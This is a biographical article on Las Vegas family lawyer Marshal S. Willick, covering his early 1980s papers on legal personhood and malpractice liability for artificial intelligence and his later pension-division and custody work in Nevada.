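# Marshal S. Willick: Nevada family lawyer and early writer on artificial intelligence and law

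## Education, first legal work and the route to artificial intelligence (1979–1983)

Marshal S. Willick is a family lawyer in Las Vegas, Nevada. He heads the Willick Law Group, which handles divorce, child custody and the division of pensions. In the 1980s he also wrote a few papers on artificial intelligence (AI) and law. In the first, published in 1983, he considered whether a court might one day treat an intelligent machine as a person, a question few lawyers had addressed. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), a survey of writing on rights for artificial entities, discusses the article among the early works on the subject.

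Willick's first name has one "l", but the contents page of AI Magazine's *Vol. 4 No. 2* (1983) credits his article to "Marshall S. Willick". The record of his *Constitutional Law and Artificial Intelligence* (1985), a conference paper on the same subject, has "Marshal", as do his professional profiles. On his profile in the lawyer directory Avvo, *Marshal Shawn Willick*, a friend's endorsement also uses "Marshall". It helps to search for both spellings when looking for his early work.

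### From Las Vegas to the state supreme court

Willick earned a bachelor's degree with honors from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, in 1979 and a law degree (J.D.) from Georgetown University Law Center in Washington, D.C., in 1982. Both dates come from *Marshal S. Willick*, an author biography from the publisher Addicus Books. He was admitted to practice in Nevada in 1982 and California in 1983, according to his American Academy of Matrimonial Lawyers (AAML) profile, *Marshal Willick*. The Lawyers.com entry *Marshal Willick* also lists his federal court admissions: the U.S. District Court for Nevada in 1982, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals in 1984 and the U.S. Supreme Court in 1986. None of these profiles lists the subject of his first degree, so it is unclear whether he ever studied computing.

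Willick's first legal job was at the Supreme Court of Nevada. Avvo lists him as a staff attorney there from 1982 to 1984, and Addicus Books describes two years on the court's central legal staff before he entered private practice. Lawyers in such posts generally work for the whole court, not for a single judge, and spend much of their time researching appeals and writing memoranda about them. In 1984 he joined a private firm, Thorndal, Backus & Maupin. The 1983 article therefore dates from his time at the court, about a year after he finished law school.

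One index tags the article with Carson City, Nevada's capital. The court's law library is there (Long 2024, in the bar magazine *Nevada Lawyer*), so the tag may well reflect Willick's work address. That is a guess, though, and the evidence for where he worked comes from the two biographies.

### Persons in the legal sense

To lawyers, a "person" is any entity that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. This includes human beings and also corporations, which can own warehouses, sign leases and pay damages in their own names. A warehouse has no legal rights or duties, so if its roof falls in on a visitor, the visitor sues the owner.

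Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, distinguishes instrumental from inherent reasons for granting legal personhood to something that is not human. Instrumental reasons are practical, such as making it easier to hold an enterprise accountable or to administer its affairs. Inherent reasons appeal to the moral worth or autonomy of the entity itself. Corporate personhood rests on instrumental reasons and doesn't require anyone to believe that a company has feelings. Someone who wants personhood for machines could argue either way, but the two arguments need quite different evidence. Chesterman, considering superintelligent machines, finds neither sufficient yet.

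In the early 1980s, the law treated robots as inanimate property, according to Freitas (1985) in *The Legal Rights of Robots*, a light-hearted piece for the magazine *Student Lawyer*. He noted that computers had no standing in the courts. A robot therefore could not commit a felony, and a man killed by one had not been murdered.

Freitas found a few cases that seemed to go the other way. In *Klein v. U.S.* (1975), a court found that pilots need not use the autopilot when landing, but that leaving it off might be evidence of a failure of due care. In *Wells v. U.S.* (1981), another court inferred negligence from a pilot's switch to manual control in a crisis. Freitas took these to be the first decisions to rank a robot's judgment above a human's. That reads a great deal into them, since both are about what a careful pilot does with the equipment in the cockpit, and the duty of care stays with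 the pilot.

Another example is *Ward v. Superior Court* (1972), which arose from a computer break-in. Investigators obtained a warrant ordering a computer to retrieve evidence of the intrusion, and Freitas joked about a machine hauled in for questioning. But the warrant doesn't imply that the computer was a legal person, since police also search houses under warrants.

### What AI meant in 1983

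AI at the time was mostly about symbols and rules. *New applications raise social and legal issues* (Roberts, 1983), an article for the trade magazine *Mini-Micro Systems*, defined it as the part of computer science that dealt with symbolic reasoning, inference and problem solving. Ordinary language was still a serious obstacle. Roberts gave the example of an office request for "data on 370 sites", sorted by state. A colleague would know at once whether this meant 370 places or places with a type of computer called the 370, but a program had no good way to tell. It might also take "Can you get me" as a question about its abilities and answer "yes".

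Expert systems were closer to commercial use. These programs gave advice in a narrow field by applying rules taken from human specialists. One of Roberts's examples interpreted mass spectrograms, charts that help chemists work out what a substance is made of. To build such a program, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed specialists and turned their rules of thumb into a form the machine could use. The program had to show the chain of rules behind each conclusion, because no doctor would operate on a patient without knowing the reasons. Roberts judged the best of these systems comparable to human specialists at their particular tasks. They had almost no general knowledge of the world, so they were limited to narrow roles.

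So the machines Willick wrote about as persons did not yet exist. Programs that read spectrograms gave courts little reason to consider whether machines had rights. But expectations had changed. Roberts reported new money from government and industry, and public attention due in large part to alarm over Japan's Fifth Generation Project, a national effort to build more intelligent computers.

Willick published his article in the summer 1983 issue of *AI Magazine* rather than in a law review. The magazine was the journal of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, the field's national society. Its readers were largely people who designed AI programs. They already knew what an expert system was, but a lawyer could explain legal personhood to them. The article began on page 5, after a notice of the association's annual conference, and the next article began on page 17. The rest of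 the issue included papers on reasoning under uncertainty and on evaluating medical diagnosis programs, along with a report on research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory.

### Earlier writing on computers and the law

Lawyers had been writing about computers for some twenty years by then. Boyd, a law professor at the University of Arizona who spent 1970–71 at Stanford as a Law and Computer Fellow, looked back on almost a decade of growing attention to them in the legal literature. Much of this early work was about finding documents. The University of Pittsburgh's Aspen system, the only one in commercial operation around 1970, indexed nearly every word in a body of statutes, so a lawyer could type in a word and get back all the provisions that contained it. Experimental systems also looked for words that tended to occur together, so a search for "automobile" might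 bring up "truck" and "highway" too.

In *Some Speculation About Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*, Buchanan and Headrick (1970) called for more than retrieval systems, which found material for lawyers but did not help them with the main work of using it. Buchanan was a computer scientist at Stanford; Headrick had a law degree and was a vice-president of Lawrence University in Wisconsin. They wrote that lawyers seldom look for a single correct answer, but use cases and statutes to construct an argument for a client. They wanted to know whether a program could help with that. It would need some ability to interpret meaning, even to distinguish a case about a parent corporation's misconduct from one about child abuse.

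Buchanan and Headrick proposed a method that resembles the one behind expert systems. A researcher would break a legal problem into smaller problems and look for the rules a lawyer uses to settle each one. They expected this to be uncomfortable, because lawyers apply complicated rules without being much aware of them, and some of those rules might turn out to have little rational basis. They still thought it worth trying, because organic chemists had come to understand their own methods better by helping to program a computer to analyse chemical data, and lawyers might gain in the same way.

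This is a different question from Willick's, which was about legal personhood. In Buchanan and Headrick's plan, even a very clever computer is an assistant to a lawyer, who keeps all the professional duties. A program could pass every test they had in mind without anyone having to decide whether it was a legal person. Nor does legal personhood require an independent ability to reason, since a corporation is a legal person but can reason only through the people who run it.

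Christopher Stone, a law professor at the University of Southern California, took another approach to personhood in *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), which proposed legal rights for forests, rivers and other natural objects. Standing is the right to bring a case before a court, and an obvious objection is that a river cannot instruct a lawyer. Stone replied that infants and corporations cannot speak for themselves either, but the law lets others speak for them, and a guardian could do the same for a river. This reasoning also matters for machines, though they were not Stone's subject, because it separates having rights from being able to claim them in person. It gives no reason, however, to think that a computer has interests worth protecting.

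Part of such an argument already existed in philosophy. Freitas credits Hilary Putnam, who was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s, as the first to address the civil rights of robots. Putnam held that discriminating between beings by the hardness or softness of their bodies would be as silly as discriminating by skin color. In Chesterman's terms this is an inherent reason. It concerns how people ought to treat a robot, not what a judge could do under existing law.

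The nearest legal predecessor to Willick's article was Lehman-Wilzig's *Frankenstein unbound. Towards a legal definition of artificial intelligence*, published in the journal *Futures* in December 1981, a year and a half earlier. Lehman-Wilzig reviewed what intelligent machines could do, in practice or in theory, and sorted the harm they might cause into four broad categories, with illustrations from research and science fiction. He then examined the principles behind several existing legal categories on which a future law of intelligent machines might build.

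Lehman-Wilzig and Willick approached much the same problem from opposite ends. Lehman-Wilzig began with "humanoid" criminality, and so with what a machine might be held responsible for. Willick, as quoted in *The History of AI Rights Research*, considered "whether to extend 'person' status to intelligent machines" and how many rights they should then have. Since a legal person has duties as well as rights, pursuing either question far leads to the other. Willick was early, but he was not the first to apply legal categories to intelligent machines.

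### How Willick came to the subject

The biographies and directory profiles do not explain why Willick wrote about AI. They go from Georgetown to the Nevada Supreme Court and then to family law, without mentioning AI or his papers on it. Avvo lists seven publications, the earliest from 1989, all on retirement benefits or jurisdiction.

Willick's article, about a dozen pages long, appeared in a June 1983 issue and must have been finished some time before. He probably worked on it during his first year at the court, or began it while still at Georgetown. As a staff attorney he had a law library at hand and did legal research every day. This helps to explain how someone so junior could write the article, but does little to explain why he chose the topic.

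Other people were also discussing the idea. Roberts, who had researched AI at the association's conferences from 1980 to 1982, imagined that machines could gain rights through company law. As corporations came to depend on AI, the line between company and computer might blur until a computer indirectly held the corporation's rights. Roberts admitted that such questions were still mostly "idle musing and cocktail-party chatter". His article appeared six months after Willick's and so cannot have prompted it, but it shows that a writer with no legal post could reach a similar idea in the same year. Willick may have picked up the question from such talk or from the earlier literature.

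One later hint of a personal interest in computers comes from Willick's Avvo profile. It lists talks he gave to other lawyers, including "Survival Utilities for the Family Lawyer: Three Little Programs" in 1992, one on personal computers in litigation in 1995, and one with tips on using a computer in a family law case in 1997. A colleague's endorsement on the profile mentions that Willick has software of his own. The interest may well go back to the early 1980s, but the first of these talks came nine years after the article, and all three treat the computer as office equipment.

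## Three papers on artificial intelligence and law (1983–1986)

Willick's article in the summer 1983 issue of AI Magazine, "Artificial Intelligence: Some Legal Approaches and Implications", starts from the history of American law granting the status of person to some groups and denying it to others. In the abstract, Willick proposes to examine the analogies a court might draw from that history if it had to decide the status of an intelligent machine, and the limits it might put on any recognition. The abstract also offers an alternative route through what Willick calls human/machine interfaces, which are combinations of human and machine whose legal status is uncertain. Willick thought it would be difficult to set an absolute limit on legal recognition.

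This is roughly how an appellate lawyer works. A judge with an unfamiliar problem looks for the settled cases it most resembles, and can do so without a theory of consciousness. This approach also means that the article is largely about what courts might do rather than what machines might deserve.

### The precedents

Jamie Harris, in *The History of AI Rights Research*, lists the precedents Willick used: enslaved people, corporations, children, fetuses, the dead and people with intellectual disabilities. Any court would have to address the standard American law on these groups, which supports several different conclusions.

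Slavery is the harshest example. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the Supreme Court held that Black Americans, enslaved or free, were not citizens and so could not sue in federal court. Southern courts nonetheless tried enslaved people for crimes, so the law treated them as persons when they were accused but as property when they made claims of their own. This history shows that a legal system can be badly wrong about who counts as a person, so the legal status of computers as property doesn't settle whether they should count. The comparison is limited, though, because enslaved people were obviously human beings, while it is disputed whether a machine is someone who can be wronged.

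Children and people with intellectual disabilities are legal persons who can act through guardians. This slightly helps the case for treating machines as legal persons, as it had helped Stone's case for rivers. But it also weakens the case, because a newborn is a person without being able to reason. Reasoning ability is therefore not what makes the newborn a person, and even a very intelligent program can't rely on its intelligence alone to qualify.

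The law recognizes the dead and the unborn for some purposes and not others. Courts carry out a dead person's will. They have long let a child inherit from a father who died before the birth, yet in *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the governing case when Willick wrote, the Supreme Court held that "person" in the Fourteenth Amendment did not include the unborn. Drawing on Christopher Stone, Solum (1992) suggests in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* that treating a fetus as a person may really give a right to its parents, who can then sue over an injury to it. A court could likewise recognize a machine for the benefit of the people around it.

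### From the corporation to the machine

Of these precedents, the corporation is the easiest to apply to a machine. In *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), the Chief Justice announced that the Court did not want to hear argument on whether the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection covered corporations, because all the justices thought it did. The amendment says "person", and Congress had drafted it after the Civil War chiefly to protect people freed from slavery. Corporations do not have all the rights of human beings. They cannot vote, and since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) they cannot invoke the privilege against self-incrimination.

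Willick's abstract allows for limited legal recognition of computer programs. Suppose a program that manages investments loses a customer's savings through an error. A court that followed the corporate precedent could reason that "person" in law does not mean "human being", and that an entity may hold some rights without holding them all. It could then ask whether recognizing the program would be useful. If the program had its own fund, the customer could sue the program and collect from the fund. The court would not need to address the program's feelings, and could refuse it every other right.

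The analogy is weakest where it depends on the people behind the corporation. Solum goes back to John Chipman Gray, whose *The Nature and Sources of the Law* (1909) is the classic discussion of legal personhood. Gray thought that a corporation was ultimately a set of relations among its stockholders, managers and others, and that calling anything a person was a fiction unless it had "intelligence" and "will". Gray knew of odder cases, such as the Roman temples and medieval churches that held rights, and an admiralty court can still find a ship "guilty". But when a court condemns a ship, the owner loses it, which gives the owner a reason to be careful next time.

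Solum suggests that the gap may be narrower than it looks, because an AI would have owners and programmers much as a corporation has stockholders and directors. But if those people make the real decisions, a customer can sue them, and there is little need for a new legal person. If they don't, the machine lacks the human beings who can understand and obey an order, and courts rely on such people to deal with corporations.

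Willick does not directly answer this objection in his abstract, but the argument from human/machine interfaces partly avoids it, because it starts with someone who is already a person. This argument does not need the corporate analogy. A patient with a pacemaker keeps every right, and so would one with artificial limbs or one who relied on an implanted device to remember things. A judge would struggle to say which replacement part ended the patient's rights.

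However, the argument protects only beings that began as human, since a program written from scratch never had a status to lose. A boundary can also be real but blurred, like the one between evening and night, and courts are used to drawing somewhat arbitrary lines, such as the one at a person's eighteenth birthday. The argument works best as a warning against any rule that depends on what a body is made of.

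Both routes also mix the instrumental and inherent reasons that Chesterman separates. The case against slavery rests on the moral worth of the enslaved people, but a judge could accept the corporate precedent in full without owing the machine anything for its own sake. Chesterman observes that debates about AI mix the two kinds of reasons, and Willick's list of precedents is an early example.

### The 1985 conference

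Two years later Willick returned to the subject in "Constitutional Law and Artificial Intelligence", a paper for the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), held in Los Angeles in August 1985. It is at most three pages long, and Harris describes it as "largely abstracted from" the earlier paper. Most of the new material is probably in the title, which specifies constitutional law and refers to the potential recognition of computers as "persons".

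A state legislature can let a new kind of entity own property and sign contracts, then change its mind the following year, but a constitutional right binds the legislature. If a court held that a computer was a person for every constitutional purpose, an owner who wanted to sell it or switch it off could face a challenge under the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans slavery. Under the Fourteenth, a state could not take the computer's life or liberty without due process. The corporate precedent doesn't go nearly that far, since people buy and sell corporations. An advocate for the computer would need the other precedents, above all slavery, and an argument about what the computer is.

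The *Proceedings of the Ninth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (1985) list Willick's paper under "Panels". It follows "Artificial Intelligence and Legal Responsibility" by Margaret Boden, a British philosopher of AI, and a paper by Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot on representing the law in a computer. Pieces by Jay BloomBecker, on computer crime, and by Yorick Wilks, Henry Thompson and John Fox come next. All of these very likely belonged to one panel, with Boden as its convener. Her title covers most of what follows, the pieces are short, and Thompson calls his own a "talk" meant to provoke debate. The panel's membership is still an inference, because the contents list does not mark where one panel ends and the next begins.

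According to Harris, Boden had cited Willick's 1983 article the year before the panel. If Boden did convene it, that citation may explain how a young Nevada lawyer came to be on the program. Edwina Rissland's contribution to the panel dealt with AI and legal reasoning, the subject Buchanan and Headrick had addressed in 1970. Willick's paper belongs with the ones on responsibility.

Wilks (1985), in *Responsible Computers?*, approached personhood through duties, whereas Willick asked whether courts might some day give a machine a status that carries rights. Wilks held that one coherent philosophical position already allowed people to say that computers had human attributes. The paper then discusses how blame and punishment might apply to computers, and how computers might take on social obligations.

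Both positions have difficulty pairing rights with responsibility. A computer that can be blamed but has no legal standing resembles the enslaved defendant, who answered to the criminal law but could claim little from it. A computer with rights may be unable to compensate anyone, and it isn't obvious what would count as punishing it, a problem Solum later named the responsibility objection. A fine, for example, would have no effect on a defendant without money. Wilks's proposal seems harder to put into practice, because a court can declare a computer's legal status but cannot make a penalty hurt it.

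Thompson (1985), in *Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, was much less willing to let machines make decisions. Thompson, who worked on AI at the University of Edinburgh, noted that society normally trains and tests people before it lets them take unsupervised professional decisions, and asked what the equivalent would be for a machine. Thompson concluded that no adequate test could exist for the specialized systems then in prospect. Nobody can stage a realistic trial of a system that launches missiles on warning of an attack. Simulation doesn't solve the problem, because the people who write it use the same categories as the people who specified the system, and so leave out the same things.

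A thermostat is safe to leave alone because temperature is almost always the only thing that matters in its job. In most jobs of any importance, the designers miss a "what if". Thompson's example is an American early-warning system that was working exactly to specification in 1960 when it raised an alert over radar echoes from the rising moon.

A machine with general intelligence might notice the moon. But Thompson saw no reliable way to test for general intelligence either, since the ability to cope with the unexpected almost by definition escapes a test prepared in advance. We assume that doctors and judges have this ability because they are human, so we don't test them for it. Thompson concluded that the only trustworthy test would be whether the machine could pass as human in ordinary life. This complicates Willick's method, because a court can reason by analogy only after it has found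 that the machine resembles a person in the respects that matter. If Thompson was right, no hearing or expert witness could establish that quickly.

### Doctors, programs and malpractice

Willick's third paper does not depend on such a finding. "Professional Malpractice and the Unauthorized Practice of Professions", published in the *Rutgers Computer & Technology Law Journal* in 1986, concerns the use of computers as decision aids. The computer in this paper is a tool for professionals, and expert systems of that kind already existed. Harris missed the paper, having found nothing by Willick on these subjects after 1985.

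Malpractice is a professional's failure to meet the standard of care owed to a client or patient. For example, a doctor in 1986 might consult a program about an infection and prescribe the penicillin it recommends to a patient who is allergic and nearly dies. Under ordinary American negligence law, the patient would have to show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably careful doctor and that this caused the injury. The doctor would probably lose, because a careful doctor would have asked about allergies. Having followed the program's advice would be a poor defense, as it would be if the advice had come from a textbook.

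If the fault was in the program, such as a wrong dosage rule that no careful doctor would have noticed, the doctor may not have been negligent. The patient's lawyer would then seek damages from the company that sold the program or the specialists who supplied its rules. The law on their liability was unsettled. The patient might win without proving negligence if a court treated the program as a product, like a defective ladder, but would have to prove it if the court treated the program as a service or as something closer to a book.

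If the doctor ignored the program's correct advice and the patient suffered, the court would again ask what a careful doctor would have done. Few doctors had such programs in 1986, so not using one could hardly be negligent in itself, and overruling it for a sound medical reason would carry little legal risk. Doctors lose some of that protection as a tool becomes more common. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radio sets, which would have warned of a storm, even though most of the industry did not use them. *Klein v. U.S.*, the autopilot case that Freitas cited, supports the same conclusion.

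Solum later described a similar shift in the law of trusts, where one person manages property for another. A trustee must not delegate the administration of the trust, but more recent courts had allowed it where delegation was usual business practice. Solum expected courts to become more tolerant of AI as more trustees used it. Under the same written rule, a doctor or trustee can thus be considered reckless for relying on a program at one time and careless for not using one later.

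The other half of Willick's title concerns unauthorized practice. States require a license to practice medicine or law, and they grant licenses to people who have completed approved training. When a doctor uses a program, the doctor holds the license. If a company sells patients the same program to diagnose their illnesses and recommend medication, someone may be practicing medicine without a license. The state can't prosecute the program, so it would have to take action against the seller, which would reply that it had only published information.

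Thompson had already warned that the easy remedy, requiring a licensed professional to approve everything, may achieve very little. Someone who only presses a button whenever a light comes on isn't supervising anything, and Thompson took the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as a sign of how poorly designers understood the combination of operator and machine. In law, however, that person would be convenient to sue. The human/machine interface, which in 1983 was a puzzle about who has rights, therefore becomes a question of who pays when the machine is used in a clinic.

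### Later citations

Few citations of Willick's article from the 1980s are documented. Boden cited it in a 1984 paper in the *Journal of Mathematical Sociology*. Boden had written the paper as a keynote address for a 1982 workshop on AI and society and must have added the reference later, since Willick's article did not come out until June 1983. The paper also cites Lehman-Wilzig's article, so its readers would have found the two earliest legal treatments together. Harris also records citations by Hu and by Fields, both in 1987.

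The malpractice article found a different audience, in medical informatics. A 1989 paper in that field cites it at least six times, to several different pages, alongside works on negligence, defective software and product liability. This fits the article's subject, since people who built programs for hospitals needed to know who might sue them more than they needed a theory of machine personhood.

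Most conspicuously, Solum's essay does not cite Willick, according to Harris. Solum, a law professor in Los Angeles, asked nearly the same question as Willick's 1985 title. In one of the essay's two scenarios, an AI claims rights under the Bill of Rights and the amendments passed after the Civil War. Solum wrote that, as far as he knew, the first legal thinker to raise such questions was Christopher Stone, who had mentioned computers in a footnote to the 1972 essay on trees. The qualification was fair, and Stone's footnote does predate Willick by eleven years, but Solum's account left out Willick's full article on the subject.

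Solum's method differs enough from Willick's to suggest that he started independently. In his scenario, a program gradually takes over from a human trustee. At first it handles payments and tax returns while the human decides how to invest. Then it becomes the better investor, and people who set up trusts begin to require the trustee to follow its advice. Eventually one of them leaves the human out to save the fee. The question of personhood thus arises from a job the program can already do. Solum needed to discuss far fewer historical groups than Willick, and could test each objection against particular duties, such as the duty to compensate for a loss.

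Hubbard's *Do Androids Dream?* (2011) proposes a test in place of analogies. An artifact should have a right to personhood if it can interact with its surroundings and engage in complex thought and communication, has a sense of itself and cares about carrying out a plan for its own life, and can live in a community with others based on at least mutual self-interest. Hubbard wrote that the underlying question had never received detailed jurisprudential analysis. That overstates the gap, given Solum's earlier work, and suggests how little notice the articles of the 1980s had received. Harris found that researchers on AI rights have often seemed unaware of colleagues' work.

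More recent landmarks in the literature include Visa Kurki's *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019) and Ryan Abbott's *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), both of which Chesterman cites. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) contrasts "fictional legal personhood", the kind corporations have, with legal identity, so the choice among precedents that Willick presented to readers of AI Magazine is still open.

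## Family-law practice in Las Vegas and any later writing on AI (1985–2026)

Willick spent only about a year at Thorndal, Backus & Maupin. His own firm, now the Willick Law Group, dates from 1985, the year of the IJCAI paper. According to the legal directory Nolo, the firm practices only family law and has an office across the street from the Las Vegas family court. Its lawyers handle divorce, custody, support, the division of property, cases in which one parent has taken a child abroad, and occasional claims over spyware. The firm conducts appeals as well as trials, which fits Willick's early experience on the staff of a supreme court.

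Willick also owns QDRO Masters, which drafts the court orders that divide pensions. In 2009 the law firm still offered this service itself. Its newsletter advertised a small fee and listed Riccio, one of the firm's attorneys, as the contact. The firm also wrote there that some firms lacked the ability or the wish to do such work.

### Offices in the profession

Much of Willick's standing among Nevada lawyers comes from his work for the bar. He edited the *Nevada Family Law Report*, the quarterly of the State Bar's Family Law Section, from 1991 to 1995, and was managing editor of the *Nevada Family Law Practice Manual* from 1993 to 2003. He chaired the section from 1995 to 1997 and was president of the Nevada chapter of the American Academy of Matrimonial Lawyers (AAML) from 2007 to 2010. The dates come from his AAML profile, and lawyers generally supply such profiles themselves.

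Willick's role in writing Nevada's ethics rules is less clear. Nolo says he chaired the bar committee that drafted the current rules. His AAML profile lists him as chair of the standing committee on ethics from 2001 to 2003 and as an ordinary member of an "Ethics 2000" committee in 2003–2004. The American Bar Association called its own revision of the model rules Ethics 2000, so the second committee may have drafted Nevada's rules, and he is not recorded as its chair.

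At the national level, Willick focused on military pensions. He chaired the American Bar Association's family-law committee on them from 1995 to 1997 and again from 1999 to 2003. According to Addicus Books, he also spoke for the whole association at congressional hearings on the subject.

### How a court divides a pension

Nevada is a community property state, so a pension that one spouse earns during the marriage belongs to both. It may be the most valuable thing they own. But a divorce decree binds only the two spouses, so the pension plan will usually keep paying the retired worker in full until a court orders otherwise.

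That second order is the qualified domestic relations order, or QDRO, which identifies the former spouse and gives the plan a formula for the payments. Strictly, the term applies to private plans under the federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, but Nevada lawyers also use it for the state's Public Employees' Retirement System (PERS). Tina Leiss, who ran PERS, explained its practice at a hearing in April 2023, according to the Nevada *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Government Affairs* (2023). Staff check that an order is clear and lawful, and return it if they cannot tell how to divide the benefit. PERS pays nothing before the worker retires and stops paying when the retiree dies.

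These rules can leave a former spouse with nothing. Leiss noted that if the worker dies before retiring, the money is likely to go to a surviving spouse or minor children, and there may be no pension to divide. The state statute, in Public.Law's *NRS 125.155*, lets a judge guard against this by making the worker buy life insurance or post a bond. Someone has to think of this at the time of the divorce, perhaps decades before the worker retires.

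The usual formula is the "time rule". The official digest in the Nevada Legislature's *SB434* defines the marital part of a public pension as the years of service during the marriage divided by the total years of service. Suppose a teacher works for 20 years, is married for 12 of them, and retires on $3,000 a month. The marital part is 12/20, and the former spouse gets half of it:

12/20 × 1/2 × $3,000 = $900 a month.

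The teacher keeps the other $2,100. Leiss gave the committee a similar case, in which 10 years of marriage during a 20-year career entitled the other spouse to 25 percent of the pension.

The rule goes back to *Gemma v. Gemma*, a 1989 Nevada Supreme Court decision. The court conceded that no method was perfect but thought this one clearly better than the others. The husband had objected that if he raised his pay through extraordinary effort after the divorce, his former wife would share in the result. The court answered that the trial judge could keep the case open and hear any complaint of unfairness when the pension began. In *Sertic v. Sertic*, the court later read *Gemma* as requiring a "wait and see" approach, in which the former spouse's share depends on the pension the worker finally receives.

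The statute complicates this a little because it forbids judges to base their valuation on any "estimated increase" from raises or promotions after the divorce. One could read this as protecting the worker's later raises or as banning guesswork, which "wait and see" avoids because it requires no estimate. Leiss had seen some orders that used the salary at retirement and others that used the salary at divorce. So $900 is the ordinary result under the time rule, but a court order can produce a different one.

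### The argument over freezing the share

The 2023 hearing was about a bill to change the rule. Senator Dina Neal wanted to freeze the former spouse's share at its value on the date of the divorce, with an exception for homemakers. Police and firefighters' unions supported the bill. Todd Ingalsbee, speaking for the firefighters, gave the example of being married for the first years of a career, then divorcing and rising through the ranks for another 20 years. He asked why a former wife's payment should depend on the final salary.

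Willick testified against the bill on his own behalf. He told the Nevada Senate Committee on Government Affairs that its supporters had misunderstood the time rule, which adjusts automatically. The rule divides the years of marriage by the years of service, so as the employee keeps working, the former spouse gets a smaller share of a larger pension.

Suppose the plan pays 2.5 percent of final salary for each year of service, and the teacher retires after 20 years on a salary of $6,000 a month. The pension is $3,000 and the former spouse gets $900, as before. If the teacher stays for 30 years at the same salary, the pension rises to $4,500, but the fraction falls from 12/20 to 12/30, so the former spouse still gets $900 and the teacher keeps the whole increase. If the salary also rises to $8,000, the pension is $6,000 and the former spouse gets $1,200.

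Willick was right that a former spouse does not collect for years worked after the divorce, but Ingalsbee had a point about raises. If the teacher earned $4,000 a month when the marriage ended, a share frozen at that salary would be half of 12 × 2.5 percent × $4,000, or $600. The other $300 of the $900 comes from later raises. Melissa Exline, another family lawyer at the hearing, defended sharing them because the later years of a career build on the earlier ones. That is reasonable for most careers, but less so when someone earns a promotion by retraining after the divorce.

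Willick's other arguments were practical. Nevada judges would still have to divide a couple's property equally, so if the law limited the former spouse's share of the pension, they would have to make up the loss from other property. He said Congress had already limited military pensions this way. By his account, the limit had raised legal fees and led to more disputes after divorce, and poorer people suffered most because they were least able to afford a lawyer who knew how to correct for it. He gave the committee no figures in his spoken testimony. His argument also depends on the frozen share being less than an equal one, which Neal disputed, because a judge has no loss to make up if raises after the divorce belong to the worker alone.

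He also argued that a freeze would deny former spouses equal protection of the law, but the committee's counsel, Heidi Chlarson, thought the bill was arguably constitutional. Its definition of a homemaker covered both men and women, and courts usually uphold a law if the legislature had a rational basis for it.

Willick disclosed a business interest in the subject when he told the senators about QDRO Masters. That interest doesn't obviously favor the side he took, because if he was right about the effects of freezing, the bill would have brought more work to lawyers like him.

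### Two cases in the Nevada Supreme Court

Willick represented a Norwegian woman in the Nevada Supreme Court case *Vaile v. Eighth Judicial District Court* (2002). Her American husband had obtained a divorce in Las Vegas. Nevada requires one spouse to have lived in the state for six weeks before filing, but neither had ever lived there, and the husband signed his complaint five days after arriving. The decree included an agreement about their two children, who went to live in Norway with their mother. In 2000 the father told a Nevada judge that the children had lived in Nevada all their lives, won custody, and took them from Norway.

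The mother asked the Nevada courts to cancel the divorce and to return the children under the Hague Convention on child abduction. Under this treaty, a court sends a wrongfully removed child back to the country where the child normally lives, so that the courts there can decide custody. The Supreme Court had to decide whether the Nevada judge had power over the divorce or the children, and whether the judge should have applied the treaty.

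The court held, by four votes to three, that the custody terms were void. Parents cannot give a court power over custody by agreeing to it, and these children had no connection with Nevada. The court ordered their return to Norway, their home. It let the divorce stand, although the trial court had lacked jurisdiction over that too. The mother had signed a document admitting that her husband was a Nevada resident, and had relied on the divorce when she planned to remarry, so she could not challenge it.

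The dissenting justices would have canceled the whole decree. The majority replied that this would hurt the mother, because the Nevada courts could not then order the children's return and she would have to start again in Texas, where the father was keeping them. Willick's client therefore lost part of her case, but that loss allowed her to get the order she most needed. Willick continued to teach jurisdiction, among other subjects. According to its flyer, most of the proceeds from the Willick Law Group's *Basics of Family Law Jurisdiction* (2012), a course for other lawyers, would go to legal aid.

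Twenty years after *Vaile*, Willick and his colleague Richard Crane appeared in *Martin v. Martin*, a Nevada Supreme Court case about a military pension. The couple's divorce settlement gave the wife half of the husband's retirement pay and required him to reimburse her for whatever she lost if he chose disability pay instead. Veterans who take disability pay must give up the same amount of retirement pay, and many do so because disability pay is tax-free. The husband retired in 2019. The next year he gave up all his retirement pay for disability pay, her payments stopped, and he refused to reimburse her.

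The husband relied on federal law, which bars state courts from dividing disability pay. In *Howell v. Howell* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court held that state courts cannot get around this by ordering the veteran to compensate a former spouse. The Nevada Court of Appeals had largely accepted the husband's position on the pension. Willick's side answered that this husband had promised the payment, whereas a judge had imposed it in *Howell*.

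The Supreme Court agreed and enforced the promise. Gwin (2023), in a summary for the law school at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, dates the decision December 1, 2022. Gwin explains that the court could not have awarded the disability pay, but the couple had a right to make the agreement and have it enforced. A former spouse's income can thus depend on whether a lawyer added one sentence to the settlement. In a teaching paper on military retirement, distributed by the training company Lorman, Willick had urged lawyers to write down what should happen for anything that could vary, including tax and the death of either spouse.

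### A guidebook, court rules and privacy

Willick has also written for people going through a divorce. In *Divorce in Nevada*, he answers 360 questions, including how quickly one can get a divorce and who decides who keeps the pets.

As part of his law reform work, Willick served for about six years, between 2013 and 2021, on a committee redrafting the procedural rules of the Las Vegas family court. A major overhaul of those rules took effect in June 2022, and the Clark County Bar Association published his guide to it that November.

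In 2025 Willick presented a more contentious proposal to the legislature. Senate Bill 432 would have let family judges close a hearing to serve a "compelling interest" and kept recordings of closed hearings confidential unless a judge found that the public interest outweighed privacy. Publishing a confidential recording could have brought up to four years in prison. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that Willick relied on a right of privacy in the Nevada Constitution. Divorce files contain bank records and accusations about children, but closing hearings gives outsiders less chance to catch false statements like the one the father in *Vaile* made in a Nevada courtroom to win custody.

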